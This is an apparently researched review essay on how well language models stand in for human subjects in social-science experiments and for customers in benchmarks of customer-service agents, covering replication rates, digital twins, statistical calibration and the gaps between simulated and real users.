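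Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran 156 text-based experiments from five psychology and management journals on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with as many simulated respondents as there were people in the original studies. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the significant main effects were again statistically significant and in the same direction. For interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, the range was 46% to 63%. But the models also produced significant results for 68% to 83% of the main effects that had not been significant in people.

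This makes a significant simulated result hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and the simulation gives a significant result 76% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. She gets 38 true discoveries and 38 false ones, and knows no more about any of the hypotheses than before. Cui and colleagues' simulations are somewhat more informative, because a reproduced effect also had to go in the right direction. Some of the nulls may also be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect, and Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated data could reveal these because it is less noisy. That might explain some of the extra findings, but it would be surprising if it explained most of them.

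The success rate is also ambiguous, because published findings are an imperfect record of how people behave. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers re-tested findings from 164 published studies with new or independent data. About half of the findings held up, often with weaker effects. The two projects cover different studies, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that reproduces three-quarters of the published effects may match the literature more closely than it matches people's behaviour.

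GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of main effects in studies that didn't involve race, but 41.5% in studies that did. Cui and colleagues suspect that training has made models reluctant to give socially undesirable answers, even when playing someone who would. A simulated study of prejudice could therefore underestimate it.

Outside the social questions, results depend heavily on the experiment. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business operations. A large Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine, and a small one reproduced three. Nearly every model failed at least once, most often on how waiting times affect what customers buy.

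### "85% as accurate as the people themselves"

The best-known digital twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, along with a personality test, five economic games and five experiments. They repeated all of these two weeks later. The researchers put each person's full interview transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person.

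The twins picked the same survey answer as the person 68.85% of the time. People picked the same answer as they had two weeks earlier 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25}\approx 0.85,$$

which is the origin of the claim that the twins are 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The division is reasonable, because nobody could be expected to predict a person better than that person's own answers do. But it doesn't mean that 85% of the twins' answers were right. Nearly a third were wrong.

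The figure should also be compared with a lower benchmark. In a later version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, predicting that everyone will give the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time.

| How to predict a person's survey answers | Correct | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with a demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
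| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person's answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about the individual is therefore already "75% as accurate as the people themselves". Adding the demographic profile barely improves on this. Using the interview closes half of the remaining gap, and using the combined data closes about two-thirds, which is still a substantial improvement.

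Most of the benefit doesn't require the full two-hour interview. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Part of the success is retrieval, since participants state the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview. For about four in ten more, the interviews give some basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

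The twins did much worse at predicting what people do with money. In the economic games, participants made decisions with real payments at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based twins' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. When people made the choices again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Adding the survey answers didn't improve the twins' predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview captures the values people profess but not how they act on them when they have incentives.

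### Training a model on past experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model rather than only prompting one. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. They tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, by how much probability it assigned to the choices people made, first for new participants in experiments it had been trained on and then for experiments outside the training data. The second test matters more to anyone who wants to simulate a study that nobody has run.

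In another test, Centaur made a series of choices, each based on its own earlier ones. This is harder than predicting a person's next choice from their real history, because a small early mistake can change every later choice. Centaur's internal activity also predicted people's brain scans consistently better than the unmodified model's did.

Critics mostly object to the conclusions drawn from these results. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and treat its match with human behaviour as a sign that it works in a similar way. But people and models can give the same answers for different reasons, as the pilot studies with misleading instructions suggested. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) criticise the claim that Centaur can simulate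 people in "any experiment expressible in natural language". A test on some held-out experiments can't establish that, because other experiments may differ from all the ones tested.

A model can also score well at predicting people's choices while giving a poor picture of the population. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on their participants' answers, and it predicted choices in the economic games with an error of 0.24, lower than that of any prompted twin. It did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone, which means its predictions could not show how many people are selfish.

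Fine-tuning seems to help with experiments in general. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies that were not in its training data, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. This is a relative improvement, so we can't tell from it how much error remained.

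### Too little variety and effects that are too large

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model chose option A in all 200 of its separate replies to a question on which 70% of people would choose A and 30% would choose B. When asked for the whole distribution at once, the model correctly described the split as 70 to 30. The usual procedure of treating each reply as one respondent therefore failed to reproduce a split that the model could describe. For a simple poll question, asking the model to estimate the percentages may work better than simulating people one by one.

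One of the most common findings in this research is that simulated respondents' answers vary less than real people's. Hullman and colleagues list half a dozen studies that report this, including one by Bisbee and colleagues from 2024. Park and colleagues measured it alongside several related distortions, first in simulations based on demographic profiles and then in simulations based on the interviews and survey answers combined.

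| Measure | People | Demographic profile | Interview and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between two survey answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Median size of experimental effects, relative to people | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

In the human data, a person's ideology only moderately predicts their other attitudes. A model given a demographic profile simulates conservatives as conservative about nearly everything, which would badly mislead a campaign looking for voters with mixed views. Richer data on each person reduced these distortions by roughly half.

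The effects are inflated partly because researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. If the spread is only 70% of what it should be, a correct difference looks 43% too large. A factor of eight is much larger than that, so the simulated groups must also have differed too much from each other, unless their answers varied far less in the experiments than in the survey.

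Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. The first version of their paper reported 0.98, but one of its five experiments had an effect size of 9.45 in people, while the others were all below 1. An outlier that large can produce a high correlation almost regardless of the other points. Without that experiment, the correlation is about 0.75. In the later version, no human effect size is larger than 0.90, so the 0.92 is more trustworthy, though it still comes from only five experiments.

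Researchers who use a simulation to plan a study will recruit too few people if the simulation inflates the effect. Suppose a simulation predicts an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and the real effect is 0.2. A researcher needs about 98 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, and about 392 for an effect of 0.2. If she trusts the simulation and recruits 98 per group, her chance of detecting the real effect is only about 29%, and she will probably conclude that it doesn't exist.

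Newer models don't necessarily give more varied answers. Demographic simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed the spread to 0.70, but those with the older GPT-4o showed little narrowing. A researcher who validates one model and then switches to its successor would have to validate the new one too.

### Groups reduced to stereotypes

A simulated sample can have the right average and still misrepresent the people it simulates. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues asked models to speak as members of particular groups, for instance about what it is like to have a certain identity. The answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expect members to say than to what members actually say. Hullman and colleagues also describe a 2024 study that found models were less consistent when playing people whose views don't fit their profile, such as a political conservative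 who is open to immigration.

Park and colleagues checked for the same problem by comparing each simulation with one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with this generic version 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic version 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. So a short profile mostly produces the model's version of an average respondent with a few adjustments, and simulating an individual takes much more data.

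Such data is expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A company might find this worthwhile if it could ask the same twins many later questions, but for a single survey it would be cheaper to ask the people themselves.

The same difficulty arises in comparisons between countries. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in a test on the European Social Survey, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt didn't mention the country. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, though the correlation varied widely between questions. Models seem to do better on familiar commercial questions. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, a method that converts a model's free-text replies into ratings ranked the products about 90% as reliably as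 repeated human surveys did.

### Tests with newer models

Most of this evidence is about models that companies have since replaced. Some results from 2026 are better, but results still depend on the model and the task.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compares three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines in an experiment. Some participants saw only the headline, and others also saw an AI-generated label such as "Unverified". Hoq and Weninger gave the models the same headlines and labels, with a profile of each participant, and applied the same statistical analysis to every set of answers.

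| Respondents | Share of variation in ratings due to labels | Gap between headlines favouring one's own side and the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | about 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | about 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | about 16.8% | none |

A researcher using any of the three models would correctly conclude that the labels matter. With GPT-5.2 she would also find that their effect is very small, while with Llama she would overestimate it by a factor of more than 50. In a new experiment she would have no human results for comparison, so she couldn't tell which model was most accurate, though the largest model would be the sensible guess.

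Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, chose effects that later human studies had supported, which avoids comparing models with unreliable findings. They rebuilt 12 classic experiments and ran them on ten models, testing 45 hypotheses. One score, which estimates how often the simulated and human data support the same conclusion, ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. When the question is whether an effect exists, a simulation that provided no evidence either way would score 0.5. A second score measures agreement about the size of effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best result was 0.29.

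The models included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so the strongest models might do better. The best way to describe participants depended on the task. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a detailed backstory for each participant instead of no description, its agreement with people rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on judgement tasks but fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four choices that researchers make when simulating respondents, including how much demographic detail to provide and how to present the answer scale. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports only the one that gives the expected result could find support for almost anything.

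Simulated participants repeatedly do poorly in strategic games. Liu and colleagues' evidence that they fall short includes a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, which used a simple money game. Shah (2025), in *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds*, reports on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to half the average wins. Perfectly logical players would all choose zero, but real people don't. ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose numbers that were too low because they overestimated how far ahead their human opponents would reason.

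Beating much simpler methods is often the hard part of simulating opinion surveys. The simulation in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.9% for Opus 5.5, both given a few examples in the prompt, and 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. On questions left out of training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figures for every group gave an error of about 5.6% on the same measure, a difference of only about one answer in 100.

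More computing time doesn't reliably help either. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of using GPT 5.4 to generate samples. The fast way was at least as good, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

A comparison can also be inconclusive because the human data are weak. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested software that learns a user's writing preferences from the edits they make to its summaries. Two versions of the software improved after a single edit when GPT-4o acted as the user, but only one of them improved with people. The human results come from 30 participants, after the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 who finished, and the eight who used the successful version mostly just deleted sentences. The simulated and human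 results differ, and it's hard to say which are closer to what careful users would do.

### Why past agreement doesn't justify substitution

Researchers who use simulated respondents often show that a model's responses match people's in a known study, then rely on the model alone for a new one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support a firm conclusion about people, for two reasons.

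The known study may be in the model's training data. Agreement would then show that the model has memorised the result, and would be little evidence of how well it predicts a study that doesn't exist yet. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, of which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested the model on new scenarios. The problem grows as researchers train models on old experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of the studies in Cui and colleagues' collection for training, so these can no longer serve as an independent test of that model.

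Researchers can rule out memorisation, at least in principle, by using a model with published training data or studying something that happened after the model's training ended. Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because even small ones can make a result badly wrong.

Suppose Democrats and Republicans both donate $50 on average to a charity. A model overestimates Democrats' donations by $3 and underestimates Republicans' by $3. Its overall average is right, and most of its individual predictions may be close, but a researcher who compares the parties will find a $6 difference that doesn't exist. Simulating more people makes this false difference look more certain. If donations have a standard deviation of $20, simulating 10,000 people per party gives a 95% margin of error of about 55 cents on the difference.

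Hullman and colleagues give an example from a related problem, in which researchers analyse data labelled by a model. Even when 90% of the labels were right, the resulting estimate could be off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher can safely substitute simulated answers for human ones only if she knows that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever she is comparing. To find that out, she has to collect human answers for that comparison, which makes the simulated ones unnecessary. This argument seems right for studies meant to settle a question. It also applies to the strong results on unpublished experiments, because a correlation of 0.85 across many experiments still allows a large error in the next one.

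Simulation can still be useful before a human study. If a charity has 20 draft appeals and money to test two, choosing them with a model that ranks appeals fairly well is better than choosing at random. The ranking will probably be least reliable when the differences between appeals are small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulated effects went in the right direction in 10 of 12 cases, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Many effects in social science are small, so this is a serious limitation even for early exploration.

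*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses simulated respondents to find badly worded survey questions. One draft survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content. Some simulated respondents answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, which showed that the question confused exposure with the ability to detect it. The question has this flaw whether or not any real person would have answered "rarely", so the method does not depend on simulated answers matching real ones. In a small test with 12 researchers, the system often identified problems that the researchers found only through separate human pilots or interviews.

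### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Statistical calibration uses a sample of real answers to correct an estimate from simulated ones. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average answer in a population, on a scale from 0 to 1. She asks $n$ people and also simulates each of them. She then simulates $N$ further people from the same population, whom she never asks. If $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average real answer, and $\bar{f}_n$ and $\bar{f}_N$ are the simulated averages for the two samples, the corrected mean is

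$$\bar{f}_N+\left(\bar{Y}_n-\bar{f}_n\right).$$

The term in brackets is the average gap between people and their own simulations. Take 200 people whose real answers average 0.50 and whose simulated answers average 0.60, along with 10,000 further simulations that average 0.62. The model runs 0.10 too high for the people she can check, so the corrected mean is

$$0.62+(0.50-0.60)=0.52.$$

Without the correction, she would have reported an incorrect estimate of 0.62, with a margin of error of only about one point because the sample was large.

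The correction works even if the model is very inaccurate. Both samples come from the same population, so the model's average error is the same in each, apart from chance, and cancels out. The result differs from the human average of 0.50 because the simulated answers for the 200 people are slightly lower on average than those for the whole population. This suggests that the 200 happened to be people who give low answers, and the formula adjusts for that.

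How far to trust that adjustment depends on how well the model tells people apart. Hullman and colleagues therefore describe a version with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}=\bar{Y}_n+\lambda\left(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n\right).$$

A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulations. With very many further simulations, chance variation in $\bar{f}_N$ disappears and the variance of the estimate is

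$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's real answer and the simulated one. The variance is smallest when $\lambda=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. Putting that weight into the formula leaves

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n},$$

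which is the variance from asking $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people and using no simulations. The table gives the result for 200 people, with the margin of error for a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | 200 people count as | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 0.2 | 208 | 6.8 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | 6.0 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | 4.9 points |
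| 0.9 | 1,053 | 3.0 points |

Using 10,000 simulations instead of an unlimited number only lowers the figure from 267 to 265, so generating more would add almost nothing. The correlation limits the gain, and it has to be quite high before simulations help much.

The choice of weight also matters. If real and simulated answers vary equally and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 0.5, which would make the estimate in the example 0.51 instead of 0.52. The full weight of 1 would not improve precision. With a correlation of 0.2, the full weight would make 200 people count as only 125, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

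Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. In the formula for a mean, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated decisions. Another study, with 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. Better models should raise these figures, but no model can predict people perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

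Calibration also relies on several assumptions:

- The people and the further simulations represent the same population, or the researcher knows how to reweight them. A gap measured on students may be wrong for pensioners.
- The model, prompt and settings are the same for both samples.
- The model hasn't trained on the human answers in the study. If it has, the gap will look smaller than it is for everybody else.
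- The answers are independent of each other, and there are enough of them to measure the gap reliably. The method removes bias on average over many studies, but any single estimate can still be off.
- The human answers really come from people, and not from a chatbot.

An experiment that uses simulated respondents still needs human answers in each condition, because a model can overestimate one group's answers more than another's. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when various corrections make experiments more precise, and provide software for dividing a budget between people and simulations.

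Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to measure the gap still needs the simulations. For a cheap survey, she probably doesn't. At a correlation of 0.35, adding simulations makes a sample of 200 people about as precise as one of 228. If participants earn $15 an hour for a five-minute survey, recruiting 28 more would cost $35 before fees. The method makes more sense when each additional participant is expensive, as in a health study, because even a 14% gain in precision could save a lot of money.

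## Tests of AI assistants with simulated and real users

A simulated customer has to keep up a conversation, while a simulated survey respondent only has to pick an answer. Each message the customer sends affects what the AI system does next. For example, if the simulated customer gives its order number without being asked, the system never has to ask for it. Small differences between simulated and real customers can therefore change whether the system succeeds.

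### A customer with a hidden brief

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, AI systems that can use software tools as well as write messages. A language model plays the customer, following a written brief that the agent can't see. The agent can look up and change orders or bookings, and must follow a policy document. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

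In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The task description also says she is in debt, sad and "very brief". The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle and tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64.

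When the conversation ends, a program works out the score

$$r = r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. This is fast and needs no judge, but an agent can get full marks while breaking a rule, for instance by processing the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

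The simulated customer can also make mistakes, such as accepting a lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers do too, and that agents should cope with this. That is a good reason to include imperfect customers, but it doesn't show that the simulator's mistakes resemble people's. This resemblance was an assumption until researchers had people play the customer.

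τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents with simulated users.

### People take the customer's place

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the simulator. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies using these simulators would therefore report scores about nine points apart for the same agent. Sonnet 4.5 may have played the customer better, or its training data may have included the tasks.

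The researchers then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then took three tasks at each number of successes from zero to five. This made the simulated success rate on the set 50%. With the US participants, the rate was 45.2%.

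The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such differences as a calibration error,

$$\sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|,$$

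where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the US participants it was 15.1 percentage points.

The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the result on hard ones. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row ($0.8^5\approx 0.33$). Tasks picked because the agent failed them five times would therefore tend to go better next time, whoever played the customer. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks, so chance would be more likely to raise the 60% than lower it. But only three tasks were at that level, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

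| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

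The gap in success between the two US groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American English. The researchers recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American English, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

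Among people aged 18–34, simulated users matched real users least closely for speakers of African American English and people in India. But the ranking of these younger groups is uncertain. About 40 people doing four tasks each gives roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level, so each success rate has a standard error of about 10 points, and an error of 18.9 is hardly distinguishable from one of 17.6.

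Seshadri and colleagues also tried telling the simulated customer to be less polite. Calibration improved for speakers of African American English and for people in India and Kenya, but got worse for speakers of Standard American English and for people in Nigeria. The new prompt moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that the results depend on the prompt. Chance could also explain many of these changes, because a task with a true success rate of 60% gives exactly three successes in five attempts only 35% of the time, so it would often change level even with the same prompt.

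### Scoring 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, 451 people in the US played the customer, between them completing all 165 tasks three times. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The researchers compared the people's messages with the models' on four measures of behaviour, each combining several features that a program can count.

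| Measure | One thing it counts | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

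For each behaviour, they calculated an overlap score

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100,$$

where $M$ is how often the simulator does something and $H$ is how often people do. If people do it in 20% of messages and the simulator in 5%, the score is $2\times 5/25\times 100=40$. A simulator that did it in 80% of messages would also score 40, as would one that did something in 1% of messages when people did it in 4%. The score depends only on the ratio, so a rare habit can count as much as a common one.

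The fourth measure counts emotional or accusing language and changes of approach in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error, so it is less specific than its name suggests.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, grouping tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulators, which is a steadier measure of difficulty than five runs with one simulator. They had people and models fill in the same survey about the conversations and measured how much the ratings differed. The User-Sim Index is the average of the four behaviour measures, calibration and agreement on ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

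| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Calibration (100 minus the error in points) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Agreement on ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

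DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much lower index and talked much less like people, but its calibration was as good as that of one group of people compared with another. Someone who only wanted to estimate an agent's success rate might reasonably prefer Claude.

More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. OpenAI's models were the exception and generally improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. One plausible reason for the lack of progress is that companies train these models to be good assistants, which teaches them to give clear and complete answers but not to write like an impatient customer. *SimulatorArena* attributes simulated users' long and polite messages to this training.

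### Customers who are too helpful

In one of the retail tasks, the customer has to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, mentioned that it didn't have the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

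Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators like this give agents an "easy mode". The agent they tested succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely suggest an alternative.

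The agent succeeded less often with the four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the brief. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which user models trained on real conversations lowered assistants' apparent performance, and interprets the drop as evidence of weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. That may be true in some cases, but a score can also fall because the simulated user plays its role badly.

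Simulators also gave more favourable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-option scale, and its overall rating of the agent was higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people, however, about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic database check had marked as failures. In some of these, the agent may have solved the problem in a way that the answer key didn't allow. In others, the customer may have missed an error, or may have been pleased to get a refund that the policy forbids. The shop and the customer could then reasonably disagree about whether the agent did well.

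Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found a similar mismatch when three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the readers rated as satisfying, and in 57.3% of all the conversations. The ratings therefore gave no indication of whether the agent had succeeded, so a simulator could match human satisfaction perfectly and still be useless for checking whether agents complete their tasks.

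Better prompts might make simulators less helpful, but the first attempt had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

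### Where the two studies seem to disagree

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderate ones, while Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made agents look too strong overall. On average, simulation also overstated success in the first study, where the agent's success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with real ones. The findings conflict mainly on the hardest tasks, where selecting tasks after five failures explains at least part of the result.

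The size of the error also differs. As a simulator, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 15.1 points in Seshadri and colleagues' study and 9.6 in Zhou and colleagues' study, where comparing people with other people gave 8.1. Even a perfect simulator would show some error in a finite sample because absolute differences can't cancel out, and this chance error should be larger with 18 tasks than with 165. The studies also used different agents, so the two figures don't show that simulation works better in one setting than in the other.

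Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers and people used a similar number of words per message. This may be because Seshadri and colleagues removed personality cues from the briefs and told everyone how to begin the conversation, which probably made people and simulators more alike. Both studies found that simulated customers were far more polite than people. Politeness markers appeared in 39.2% of simulated messages and 19.9% of human ones in Zhou and colleagues' study, and in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of human ones in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

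Both studies paid people to play customers from a brief. These participants had no real problem to resolve, such as an air purifier to return, so they may have behaved differently from real customers, which could bias the results in either direction. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some participants may have overlooked a request in the brief, which is less likely when the request is your own. But a real customer who is about to lose money might be angrier and harder to serve.

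Quality control can also remove realistic behaviour. Paid studies normally discard careless work, but real shop customers can be careless too. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants hadn't followed the brief with reasonable effort. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable.

### Whether the scores detect bad simulators

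A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), avoided role-play in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by using 351 sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on things they wanted, such as web apps and games. They also tested the scoring methods by deliberately adding flaws to simulated users. One version approved broken work, while others pursued the wrong goal, stopped too early or favoured a particular agent. A good scoring method should give these users lower marks than the unaltered ones.

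Three existing sets of measures, including the one from *SimulatorArena*, each detected only five or six of the ten kinds of damage. Their combined scores even favoured the users who had been told to accept broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index also did badly. For five kinds of damage, the researchers estimated that it would rank a group of unspoiled users above a group of spoiled ones between 55% and 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The index compares averages for whole populations, so it can miss a user who talks normally while asking for the wrong thing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues were also using it on a different kind of task from the customer service it was designed for.

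All ten kinds of damage reliably lowered the average score on the researchers' own measures. But when the damage was a user who stopped too early, the undamaged conversation scored higher in just 56% of pairs. At a threshold that let through 5% of the conversations with damaged goals, constraints or personas, their best measure kept only 10% of the undamaged ones. So the measures can help to compare simulators over many conversations, but they are poor at identifying individual bad conversations.

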